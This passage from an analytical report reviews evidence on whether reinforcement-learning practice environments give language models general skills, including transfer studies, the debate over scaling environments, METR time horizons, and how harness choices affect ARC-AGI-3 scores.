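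Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". ALFWorld's tasks are only two steps shorter than Sokoban's on average, so planning complexity can hardly explain the gap between the two. Judging by the table, another possible explanation is that ALFWorld did the most harm because the model learned the most there.

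To test this, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban model for twice as long, until it had gained 68.4 points at the puzzle. Its average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points, still less than the 6.7 points lost by the model trained on ALFWorld. But on SciWorld, which had been the study's most striking example of Sokoban's advantage, its score fell to 9.7%, slightly below the ALFWorld model's 10.0%.

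Liu and colleagues also varied the richness of the descriptions directly by adding irrelevant details, such as a statement that the wall is painted blue, to half of the training attempts. The task and the reward stayed the same. The model trained in WebShop with these details scored 25.8% in ALFWorld, compared with 17.0% after training without them and 21.9% before any WebShop training. The models trained in Sokoban and ALFWorld benefited less, by a little over one point on average. The details reduced the harm from training, but eight of the nine held-out scores were still below their starting level.

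Reasoning in writing before each action had a larger effect. After ALFWorld training, a model that reasoned step by step scored 30.5% in WebShop, and one that only produced actions scored 1.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that without reasoning, a model learns shortcuts that work only in the training environment. Some of the difference may instead come from how the models were tested, because the action-only model also took the WebShop test without reasoning, and the comparison includes no untrained model tested the same way. Models trained in WebShop and SciWorld also did slightly better at Sokoban without reasoning.

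Earlier training also affected how well a model kept its skills when it trained in a new environment. The model in the table had first received supervised examples from every environment except Sokoban. When it then trained in Sokoban, its WebShop score fell from 38.3% to 34.0%, while the score of a version without the supervised stage fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. When the models trained in WebShop instead, the Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with the supervised stage and stayed at about 12.5% without it. The supervised examples helped the model keep the skills they covered, but made it lose more of the one they left out.

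### Earlier evidence from mathematics and code

Two 2025 studies of transfer from mathematics and code appear to disagree. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.87 points in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in others. Results varied widely, and eight of the 18 models got worse even in the subjects they had trained on.

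Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which they trained copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from either mathematics, coding, or knowledge-based fields such as medicine and law. Mathematics training also helped with coding, but neither mathematics nor coding training helped with the knowledge-based subjects. They argue that mathematics and coding both involve reasoning in definite steps with precise rules, whereas a legal question may require interpreting a long document or weighing conflicting evidence. Knowledge-based training made the model worse at its own subjects but better at mathematics, which is hard to explain by similarity between subjects.

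The gap between trained and untrained subjects grew as mathematics training continued, then levelled off. The effect of mathematics training on other subjects also varied by model. A version of Qwen with 1.5 billion weights lost 1.81 points in those subjects, while a version of Llama with 3 billion gained 1.41.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, were more optimistic about reinforcement learning. They trained a version of Qwen3 with 14 billion weights on about 47,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks. The averages below are calculated from the individual benchmark scores.

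| Type of test | Before training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 51.0% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7% | 53.2% |

Supervised training on worked solutions to the same problems raised the mathematics average almost as much, to 49.8%, but cut the average on the last group of tests to 21.1%. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning disturbs a model's other abilities less than supervised training does.

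About two-thirds of the large gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Supervised training raised that score to 68.6%, so the improvement did not depend on reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues started with a model that had only been pretrained and had never learned to answer questions in a set format, so much of the improvement may come from learning to produce a usable answer. Hu and colleagues started with models that could already do this, which may be one reason they found less transfer.

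In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the Qwen3 model from Huan and colleagues' study on that study's mathematics problems, and did the same with a version of Google's Gemma 3 that could already follow instructions. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved where the other got worse, so whether the same training set helps or harms other skills can depend on the model.

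Cheng and colleagues explain this in terms of strategies. They suppose that a model first chooses a strategy, such as algebra or exhaustive search, and then carries it out. Training makes the strategies that earned rewards more likely, and this preference spreads to new problems that resemble the training problems. In an idealised version of their theory, the chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new problem becomes:

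chance after training = original chance of strategies that are both favoured and valid ÷ original chance of all favoured strategies

"Favoured" means favoured by the training, and "valid" means able to solve the new problem. Suppose a model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and training favours A and B. The model will then use A 62.5% of the time, B 37.5% and C never. Its chance of choosing correctly rises from 50% to 62.5% on a new problem that only A can solve, but falls from 20% to zero on one that only C can solve, even though the model retains the knowledge needed to carry out C.

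Cheng and colleagues found some support for this in the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question, counted over equal numbers of answers, fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 afterwards. But 12.7% of the model's answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts at the same question before training. Those strategies may not have been new, since 16 attempts could have missed ones the model rarely used.

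The theory helps explain why the same environment can be good practice for one model and bad practice for another. Transfer depends on which strategies the training rewards, which ones the new task needs, and which ones the model already tended to use.

### Larger models and more realistic work

The experiments described so far used models with at most 32 billion weights, and those that tested agents used simple games, shops and simulated rooms. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger model and an environment closer to a real job. The environment, Corecraft, simulates customer support at a fictional seller of computer parts. It contains more than 2,500 records, including orders, products and warranty policies, and gives the agent 23 tools. A task might require the agent to find an incompatible part in a customer's order, recommend a replacement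 and work out the new total.

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion weights, on 1,000 of these tasks in a single pass. A language model graded each answer against a rubric written by experts, and the reward was the share of criteria met. On 150 held-out tasks from the same company, the share in which the model met every criterion rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, almost level with GPT-5.1's 36.86%.

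The model also improved on outside benchmarks that it had not trained on.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | making one correct tool call | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL Parallel | making several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | customer service for a shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

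Toolathlon is the most informative of these, because its tasks include grading coursework and managing servers, which have little to do with selling computer parts. The number of tasks the model completed in all three runs rose from 10 to 19 out of 108. Its average number of steps per task also rose, from 27.9 to 33.2. Mehta and colleagues think the extra steps reflect more thorough checking. Relative to the gain in the training environment, the model's skills transferred much better than in Xi and colleagues' study.

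However, Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in showing that the environments it sells produce general skills. They attribute the gains to the quality, diversity and realism of Corecraft's tasks, but acknowledge that they did not train the model in a simpler or less realistic version for comparison. Liu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that realism contributed. All four outside benchmarks also test tool use, so they would not reveal harm to other skills, such as writing.

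Evidence from other large models conflicts. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek reports that reinforcement learning limited to search and coding environments did not improve its model's scores on outside tests of tool use, but training on artificial tasks with many different tools did. DeepSeek used an AI agent to create 4,417 such tasks, including planning a trip within a complicated budget. These tasks resemble the outside tests more than coding does, so the result is consistent with transfer between similar kinds of work. By contrast, the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that large-scale training on coding tasks also improved a model's performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. The two models differed in too many ways for anyone to say why coding practice carried over in one case and not the other.

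These experiments support some cautious conclusions about frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra. A large gain in a trained environment is weak evidence of a similar gain elsewhere, because average gains in other environments were nearly always smaller and sometimes negative. Transfer is more likely when two tasks share a practical skill, such as writing a search query, than when they only share a similar setting. Training can also damage skills it did not cover, so a developer that wants to claim broad improvement needs to test the model on tasks it was not trained on, including ones with no obvious connection to the training.

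The experiments do not show how much transfer a frontier model gets. Xi and colleagues' ratio of one to twelve is not a reliable guide to Astra, which started from far more extensive pretraining and probably practised in many more environments. A stronger model may learn more general habits from the same task. But Hu and colleagues found that among related open models, the larger ones gained more in their trained subjects without a matching gain elsewhere, so size alone may not be enough to improve transfer. Outsiders cannot measure Astra's transfer directly because they have neither a list of its environments nor a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning.

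## Does adding more environments produce general ability?

Most of the transfer experiments trained a model in one or a few environments, while the leading developers buy hundreds of them and expect the larger number to change the result. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel describes this as their main research bet. They expect a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments to acquire general problem-solving skills, such as making progress for weeks on an open-ended task despite errors and ambiguity. Such a model would be more or less AGI, even though nobody had trained it for most of the jobs it could do.

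### The case for the bet

The dot-product formula gives one reason to expect variety to help. Suppose every environment rewards a habit that is useful everywhere, such as checking a result, and also some tricks that work nowhere else. Each environment's gradient then has a shared part and a private part. Suppose too that the private parts are at right angles to the shared part and to one another, so that a trick from one environment neither helps nor hurts in any other. When the developer trains on n environments with equal weight, the shared parts reinforce one another, while each private part contributes only 1/n of its strength. One small training step then produces these gains:

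gain in each training environment = α × (S + P/n)

gain in a new environment = α × S

S is the squared length of the shared part, and P is the squared length of a private part. If P is 11 times S, training in a single environment helps in other environments one-twelfth as much as it helps in the training environment, which is the average ratio Xi and colleagues measured. The ratio rises quickly as n grows.

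| Training environments | Gain in a new environment, as a share of the gain in a training environment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 11 | 50% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

In this toy model, adding environments leaves the gain in a new environment the same size but shrinks the specialised learning, so the trained system relies less on any one environment's quirks. This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If many environments share a quirk, such as a list of valid actions, the reinforcement for exploiting it accumulates just as the reinforcement for useful habits does. Performance on a new task that does not reward the shared habit does not improve, however many environments the developer adds. Much of the dispute is about whether building a business rewards the same habits as repairing code.

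Patel estimates that models learn about a millionth as efficiently as a person during training, but optimists reply that a developer trains a model once and can spread the expense over billions of sessions. Users care how well the model learns within a session, and Patel agrees that this has improved with more reinforcement learning. Employers often say that a new hire takes six months to become productive. If a model could hold six months of work in its context (the text it can handle at one time), it might never need to change its weights on the job. Optimists also point out that problems language-processing researchers had considered fundamental disappeared as developers put more computing power into language models.

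### Why the bet might fail

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first because developers train them on every programming problem they can find. He also suspects that companies choose environments with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models score so well on tests and still make elementary mistakes at work.

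One reply is that thousands of environments give a model 10,000 hours of practice in each of many professions, so that it rarely meets a job it has not practised. Such a model would be very useful, but Sutskever's point about generalisation would still stand, and this reply does not address jobs that a model cannot practise. A stronger reply distinguishes learning during training from learning within a session. Sutskever's students differ in how much they learn from each hour of training, whereas Astra's results on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a model can learn slowly in training and still learn fast within a session.

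Patel's own doubt is about long tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when users give it long ones. Patel tentatively takes this as a sign that skill at short tasks does not automatically carry over to long ones. If it doesn't, practice at office tasks would hardly prepare a model to build a company from scratch. But Amodei was talking about the amount of text a model handles, and a developer can train on longer contexts. A long task also doesn't always require a long context, since an agent can work for days while keeping only its recent notes in view.

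Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed have a more basic objection, which they call the big world hypothesis. An agent is far smaller than the world it acts in, so it cannot store the right response to every situation and has to keep learning as it meets new ones. Faster computers do not solve this, because they are part of the world and make it more complicated. Any set of simulators that a developer builds before release will therefore leave out most of what the model later encounters. A supporter of the bet can accept this and reply that the environments don't have to cover the world if they teach a model how to find out what it needs to know, as a new employee does. The remaining disagreement is about whether a model can learn enough after release without changing its weights.

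Patel thinks it cannot. While a model works, it stores a record of everything in its context. For Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, he estimates that this record takes 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much information as pretraining stores per token. An hour of video is about a million tokens, so storing it this way would take about 320 gigabytes. Brockman expects written notes to fill much of the gap. Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill, and compares them to a series of students who each try the saxophone for the first time with only the previous student's notes.

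Patel therefore wants developers to train on what models learn in use, which he considers the most valuable data they have. One method, on-policy self-distillation, starts with a model that has a long session in its context, including what went wrong. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model makes the same predictions without the session in its context. This needs no outside grader and gives feedback on every token instead of a single reward at the end, but it works only if the model learned the right lessons during the session. In Patel's forecast for the end of 2027, practice environments make an agent competent enough to start work, and experience then extends its skills to similar kinds of work. If he is right, adding environments is an essential step towards general ability but cannot produce it alone.

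Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra, imagined AI that is extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, while a gap between simulation and reality persists. He thinks this is unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises somewhat in practice.

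John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, shared the concern. A model may write far more code than a person can, but it doesn't make its user 100 times as productive, he said, because progress is limited by whatever the model does badly, such as exercising judgement or checking its own work. He has seen people greet a new model as AGI and then find it dumb after a month or so, and he expects this to happen again. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the company Baseten, described a common reply that once an agent is even 0.1% better than every human researcher, a company can run hundreds of thousands of copies, enough to make up for the bottlenecks. But copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so running more of them would help least with the judgement and checking Schulman mentioned.

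### More attempts, more tasks or more rules

The bet is hard to test partly because "more environments" can mean several things. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment by its rules, which determine what actions an agent can take, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it receives. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting point and a check for success. A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task. The table gives examples for a simulated expense system.

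| What the developer adds | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | the rules and the tasks | a thousand more attempts at the same claim |
| Tasks | the rules | claims for other employees, trips and spending limits |
| Environments | neither | a system with different commands, delayed approval or no error messages |

Zhang and colleagues count two environments as the same if no agent could tell them apart by acting in them and observing the results, even if different code runs underneath. A supplier's count of environments can therefore be misleading. If a generator of web tasks has only made sure that the pages and paths each task needs will work, they classify it as adding tasks, not environments. A developer that buys hundreds of copied websites of that kind may be getting many new tasks but few new sets of rules.

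They argue that more trajectories and tasks improve an agent within one set of rules, but that it learns to adapt to rule changes only by training under new rules. Several experiments from 2026 are relevant to this claim.

### Four kinds of coding problem

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, compared the effect of more training problems with the effect of more varied ones. They trained small models on coding problems, then tested them on new coding problems and on mathematics. Increasing the number of real coding problems from 25,000 to 81,000 made little difference, because scores levelled off early in both cases.

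They then had a language model write 20,000 artificial problems, either all for one environment or 5,000 for each of four. All four environments involve short programs, such as one that adds up the even numbers in a list.

- In induction, the model sees examples, such as the list 1, 2, 4 producing 6, and has to write the program.
- In deduction, it sees the program and the list and has to predict the output.
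- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find a list that produces it.
- In fuzzing, it sees the program and a test, such as "the total is never smaller than the largest number in the list", and has to find a list that makes the test fail. The list 5, 2 does so, because its total is 2.

Spreading the training problems over four environments, instead of using induction alone, significantly improved the mathematics scores of a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion weights. On coding, it slightly lowered pass@1 but raised pass@10. Training only on induction had also made the model too specialised in easy problems at the expense of medium ones, which the mixture avoided. Both this model and a similar-sized version of Llama did better at mathematics after training on the 20,000 mixed problems than after training on 25,000 real coding problems.

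These results show that variety can help more than volume. They are weaker evidence that the number of environments matters, because the single-environment run used only induction. To predict a program's output in the deduction problems, a model has to work through a calculation step by step, as it does in mathematics, so those problems alone might have produced most of the gain. Hu and colleagues also found that coding and mathematics are unusually close, so a test on law or medicine would have been harder for the mixture to pass.

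### One computer, many subjects

A single environment can hold very different kinds of task. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a virtual computer with only a command line, a file editor and a way to finish the task. The training questions were about encyclopedia articles, fiction, news, exams and other documents, which the researchers stored as files, sometimes alongside irrelevant files. They trained two versions of Qwen3, a general model with 4 billion weights and a coding model with 30 billion, and tested them on other material. All scores in the table are from tests in which the models could use the computer.

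| Test | 4 billion, before | 4 billion, after | 30 billion, before | 30 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5 | 53.3 | 41.5 | 42.7 |
| Physics | 25.6 | 30.3 | 28.9 | 29.3 |
| Chemistry | 49.3 | 63.3 | 54.0 | 56.7 |
| Biomedicine | 9.4 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 17.6 |
| Long documents | 10.5 | 17.6 | 23.9 | 36.1 |
| Following instructions | 29.0 | 38.7 | 40.3 | 38.0 |
| Software engineering | 11.2 | 12.8 | 45.0 | 48.0 |

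The smaller model improved on every test, but mainly because it had learned to use the computer. Before training, it scored 46.0 in mathematics without the computer and only 32.5 with it, and it used the computer aimlessly, averaging 23.7 turns per task. Training cut the average to 7.0 turns. Its average score without the computer rose by only 1.5 points across the six non-coding subjects. The larger model, which already used the computer well, gained 12.2 points on long documents, the test most like its training, and an average of 0.3 points on the other five non-coding subjects.

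Cheng and colleagues also varied the training tasks while keeping the same computer. For the smaller model, training on software engineering raised the average of the six non-coding scores by 0.2 points, compared with 8.0 for mathematics and 10.0 for the general documents. Each case used one environment, so the differences came from the choice of tasks. This result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' position, because the tests used the same computer as the training. It also suggests that a developer may not need thousands of environments to cover office work, since people do most of it on one kind of machine. Brockman's spring standard for AGI, the ability to do almost any intellectual task at a computer, requires handling many kinds of task under roughly one set of rules.

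### Changing the harness

Even on the same computer, the harness can change from one product to the next. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an agent's skill depends on the harness. They divided it into five parts: the instructions, the tools, the form in which results appear, the handling of past messages and the workflow. They made three versions of each part, which gives 3⁵, or 243, possible harnesses. In one version of the tools, for instance, the names are meaningless codes and some of the tools do nothing. The researchers selected 18 of the 243 harnesses for training. In these 18, each version of a part appears exactly twice with each version of every other part.

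The table shows how a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights scored on general office-style tasks it had not practised. The new combinations are 18 harnesses outside the training set. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding product, and its harness was not used in training.

| Training | Standard harness | New combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 34.8 | 37.6 |
| Standard harness only | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
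| 18 harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

The agent trained in one harness lost almost 12 points when the harness changed, although the tasks were the same. Training in 18 harnesses reduced the loss to one point, with almost no loss in the standard harness. The new combinations reuse parts the agent had already seen, so Claude Code is the stricter test. On that test, the benefit of training in 18 harnesses was 3.6 points, and the agent still scored ten points below its result in the standard harness.

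More variety was not always better. In tests on a smaller model, training in 18 well-chosen harnesses worked better than training in 18 random ones or in all 243, even though the full set included the harnesses used in the test. Training was fixed at 300 steps of 16 tasks, or 4,800 tasks in total. That allows about 270 tasks per harness with 18 harnesses but only about 20 with 243, which may be too few to learn from. The toy model leaves out this tradeoff between the number of harnesses and the amount of practice in each.

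Bai and colleagues show that training in a variety of harnesses makes a skill less fragile, which matters to customers whose harness differs from the developer's. They do not show that it creates skills for new kinds of work. On their hardest test, a set of professional workflows, the larger model trained in 18 harnesses succeeded only 15.5% of the time in the new combinations and 14.2% in Claude Code.

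### Fitting the environment to the learner

A developer can also change an existing environment once the model always succeeds in it and has nothing left to learn from it. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that examines a model's attempts, looks for a weakness and alters the environment to expose it. For example, if an agent always puts a clean mug on the desk successfully, the software can hide the mug in a closed drawer so that the agent has to search for it. The software keeps the original grader, which avoids the effort and errors of writing a new one.

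The researchers trained one copy of a model with 8 billion weights in the original environments and another in the adapted ones. In ALFWorld, adaptation raised success on familiar types of household task from 81.4% to 87.9%, but success on unfamiliar types was slightly lower, at 88.8% compared with 89.6%. In WebShop, adaptation raised success from 66.0% to 67.4%. Adapting the environments therefore made training more effective but did not broaden the resulting skill.

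Huang and colleagues also report a gain of 9.0 points on unfamiliar household tasks, but with a different method, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives the agent written advice that a separate step extracts from earlier attempts. They used this method on a software repair test, adding up to 300 environments, and found that choosing each new environment for what the agent still got wrong helped more than adding more of the same kind. The model scored 47.7% without advice, 52.1% with advice from 300 original environments, 50.4% with advice from 300 machine-generated ones, and 54.8% with advice from 300 adapted to the agent's errors.

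### What the progress of frontier models shows

All these experiments used small models. Frontier models provide a larger but less controlled test, because developers have expanded pretraining, reinforcement learning and their sets of environments together. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model completes such tasks half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These figures make Patel's worry about long tasks look weaker, at least for software.

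Tasks that are hard to score matter more for the bet because developers find them hardest to turn into practice. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on these tasks too. They are improving from a low level, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A supporter of the bet would expect the improvement, but it could also come from better pretraining or from practice with rubrics on similar tasks.

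The time horizon is an imperfect measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models have been above this range since early 2025, so it does not explain the recent increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long people take changes the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR's data are better evidence of rapid growth than of any particular number of hours.

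The figures are lower for real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At a success rate of 80%, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam compares estimates built on another index with a different kind of record, so the exact ratios mean little. The gap still fits Millidge's scenario, in which a model does better in tests than in the messier work those tests represent. It appears even inside AI companies, where much of the work is software and research, which developers know best how to simulate.

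In September 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that replacing today's flawed environments with good ones should continue the existing trend in AI progress, not produce the sudden jump some people expect. His reason was that developers have been improving their environments all along, so the trend already includes the benefits. METR's figures are close to his prediction, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is only slightly shorter than the four months Newsroom America gives for the earlier version of the plot.

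However, trends sometimes change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* documents a clear acceleration in several measures at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, when developers adopted a new kind of training. A better supply of environments is a smaller change than the new training was, so Greenblatt's argument is still a reasonable default. Epoch AI also warns that its measures lean towards programming and mathematics, and that progress may have accelerated less on tasks whose results are harder to check.

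The most impressive AI results of 2026 have been in mathematics. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, according to The Decoder. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra had helped improve two results about prime numbers.

Nobody could have trained a model on the answers to these problems, because nobody had them, so the results refute the idea that a model can only repeat what it has practised. But mathematics is also the field that suits training best, because attempts take few resources and a computer can check a formal proof. Supporters of the labs' bet would have predicted great success there, and so would Ord, who expects reinforcement learning to produce deep skill in the areas that developers select. The two sides disagree about work such as running a company or winning a lawsuit,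 where an AI system cannot try again a thousand times, and success with proofs is not evidence for either side's view of such work.

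## How much can a benchmark score say about general ability?

A lawsuit can't be repeated under the same conditions, so a benchmark of general ability needs another kind of task. One option is to invent small problems that no model can have practised and measure how efficiently models learn them. The ARC Prize Foundation did this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 simple computer games without instructions, released in March 2026. The leading models scored below 1% that spring. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, and OpenAI put the higher figure near the top of its launch announcement.

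### Learning a game from scratch

In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

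To keep the games different from one another, the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. ARC Prize uses 55 of the private games, called the semi-private set, to test commercial models. It has to send these games to the developers' servers, so some leakage is possible. ARC Prize keeps the other 55 for a competition.

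Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, though a typical person may fail at many of them.

The score depends on how many actions a model uses compared with people:

level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)²

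The human baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 and the model uses 20 actions, it scores 25%. If it uses 100, it scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer doesn't lower a model's score.

Later levels carry more weight. The five levels of a five-level game are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the score. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. A model that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. A middling score can result from unfinished games, inefficient play or both.

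A score of 100% is a higher standard than it sounds, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from logs of human play that the average tester scored 48%.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

The table shows how scores on the semi-private games rose during 2026.

| When | Model | Harness | Score |
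|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | standard | 0.40% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | standard | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | provider adapter | 99.9% |

By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

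ARC Prize studied 160 recorded attempts for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often noticed what a key did, such as rotating an object, but did not work out how that would help them win. They also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris and Frogger, and wasted moves testing rules from those games. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what a click did, but it never recovered on the second level, which required the real rule.

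ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra recorded objects, positions and rules in its own compact notation, which it used to plan sequences of moves. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only people who completed each level, so Astra was more efficient than the typical successful player. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

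ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find a route, then added programs for combat and for moving guards. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. The earlier models had not habitually checked their theories against the evidence. The human testers had no such tools, so results from this harness are not comparable with theirs.

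### How much of the score comes from the harness?

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The provider adapter uses memory features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises older parts of a long session (compaction). ARC Prize tested both setups at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

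| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness (nearest $100) | Cost, provider adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
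| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. At that setting the model presumably had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from better access to the game's history. Reasoning effort changed the score by about three points with the adapter and by up to 45 in the standard harness.

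The higher-scoring runs were also cheaper. The 99.9% run cost an average of about $342 per game across 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $18 for each game they completed, including a $5 bonus.

OpenAI had objected to the standard harness in July, after Sol scored 7.8%. It found that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated a sixth as much text.

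François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the objection. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He conceded that different settings make companies harder to compare, and asked anyone using such settings to report them and the cost.

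Both harnesses are defensible. Human testers could remember the reasoning behind their last move, so removing that reasoning from a model puts it at a disadvantage. The adapter is also closer to the products OpenAI sells. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where the model itself must select what to write down, and Astra is still far from doing so.

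OpenAI's launch table compares Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, from the standard harness, so part of the gain comes from the software rather than the new model. (In text copies of the table, a footnote number runs into Sol's score and makes it look like 17.8%.) TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still an eightfold increase. A note on OpenAI's launch-day scorecard estimates that Sol would score about 30% in the harness that gave Astra 99.9%, and comparing 99.9% with that estimate is also fair.

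### Harnesses built for the benchmark

Some developers build a harness specifically for these games. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to develop harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% either way.

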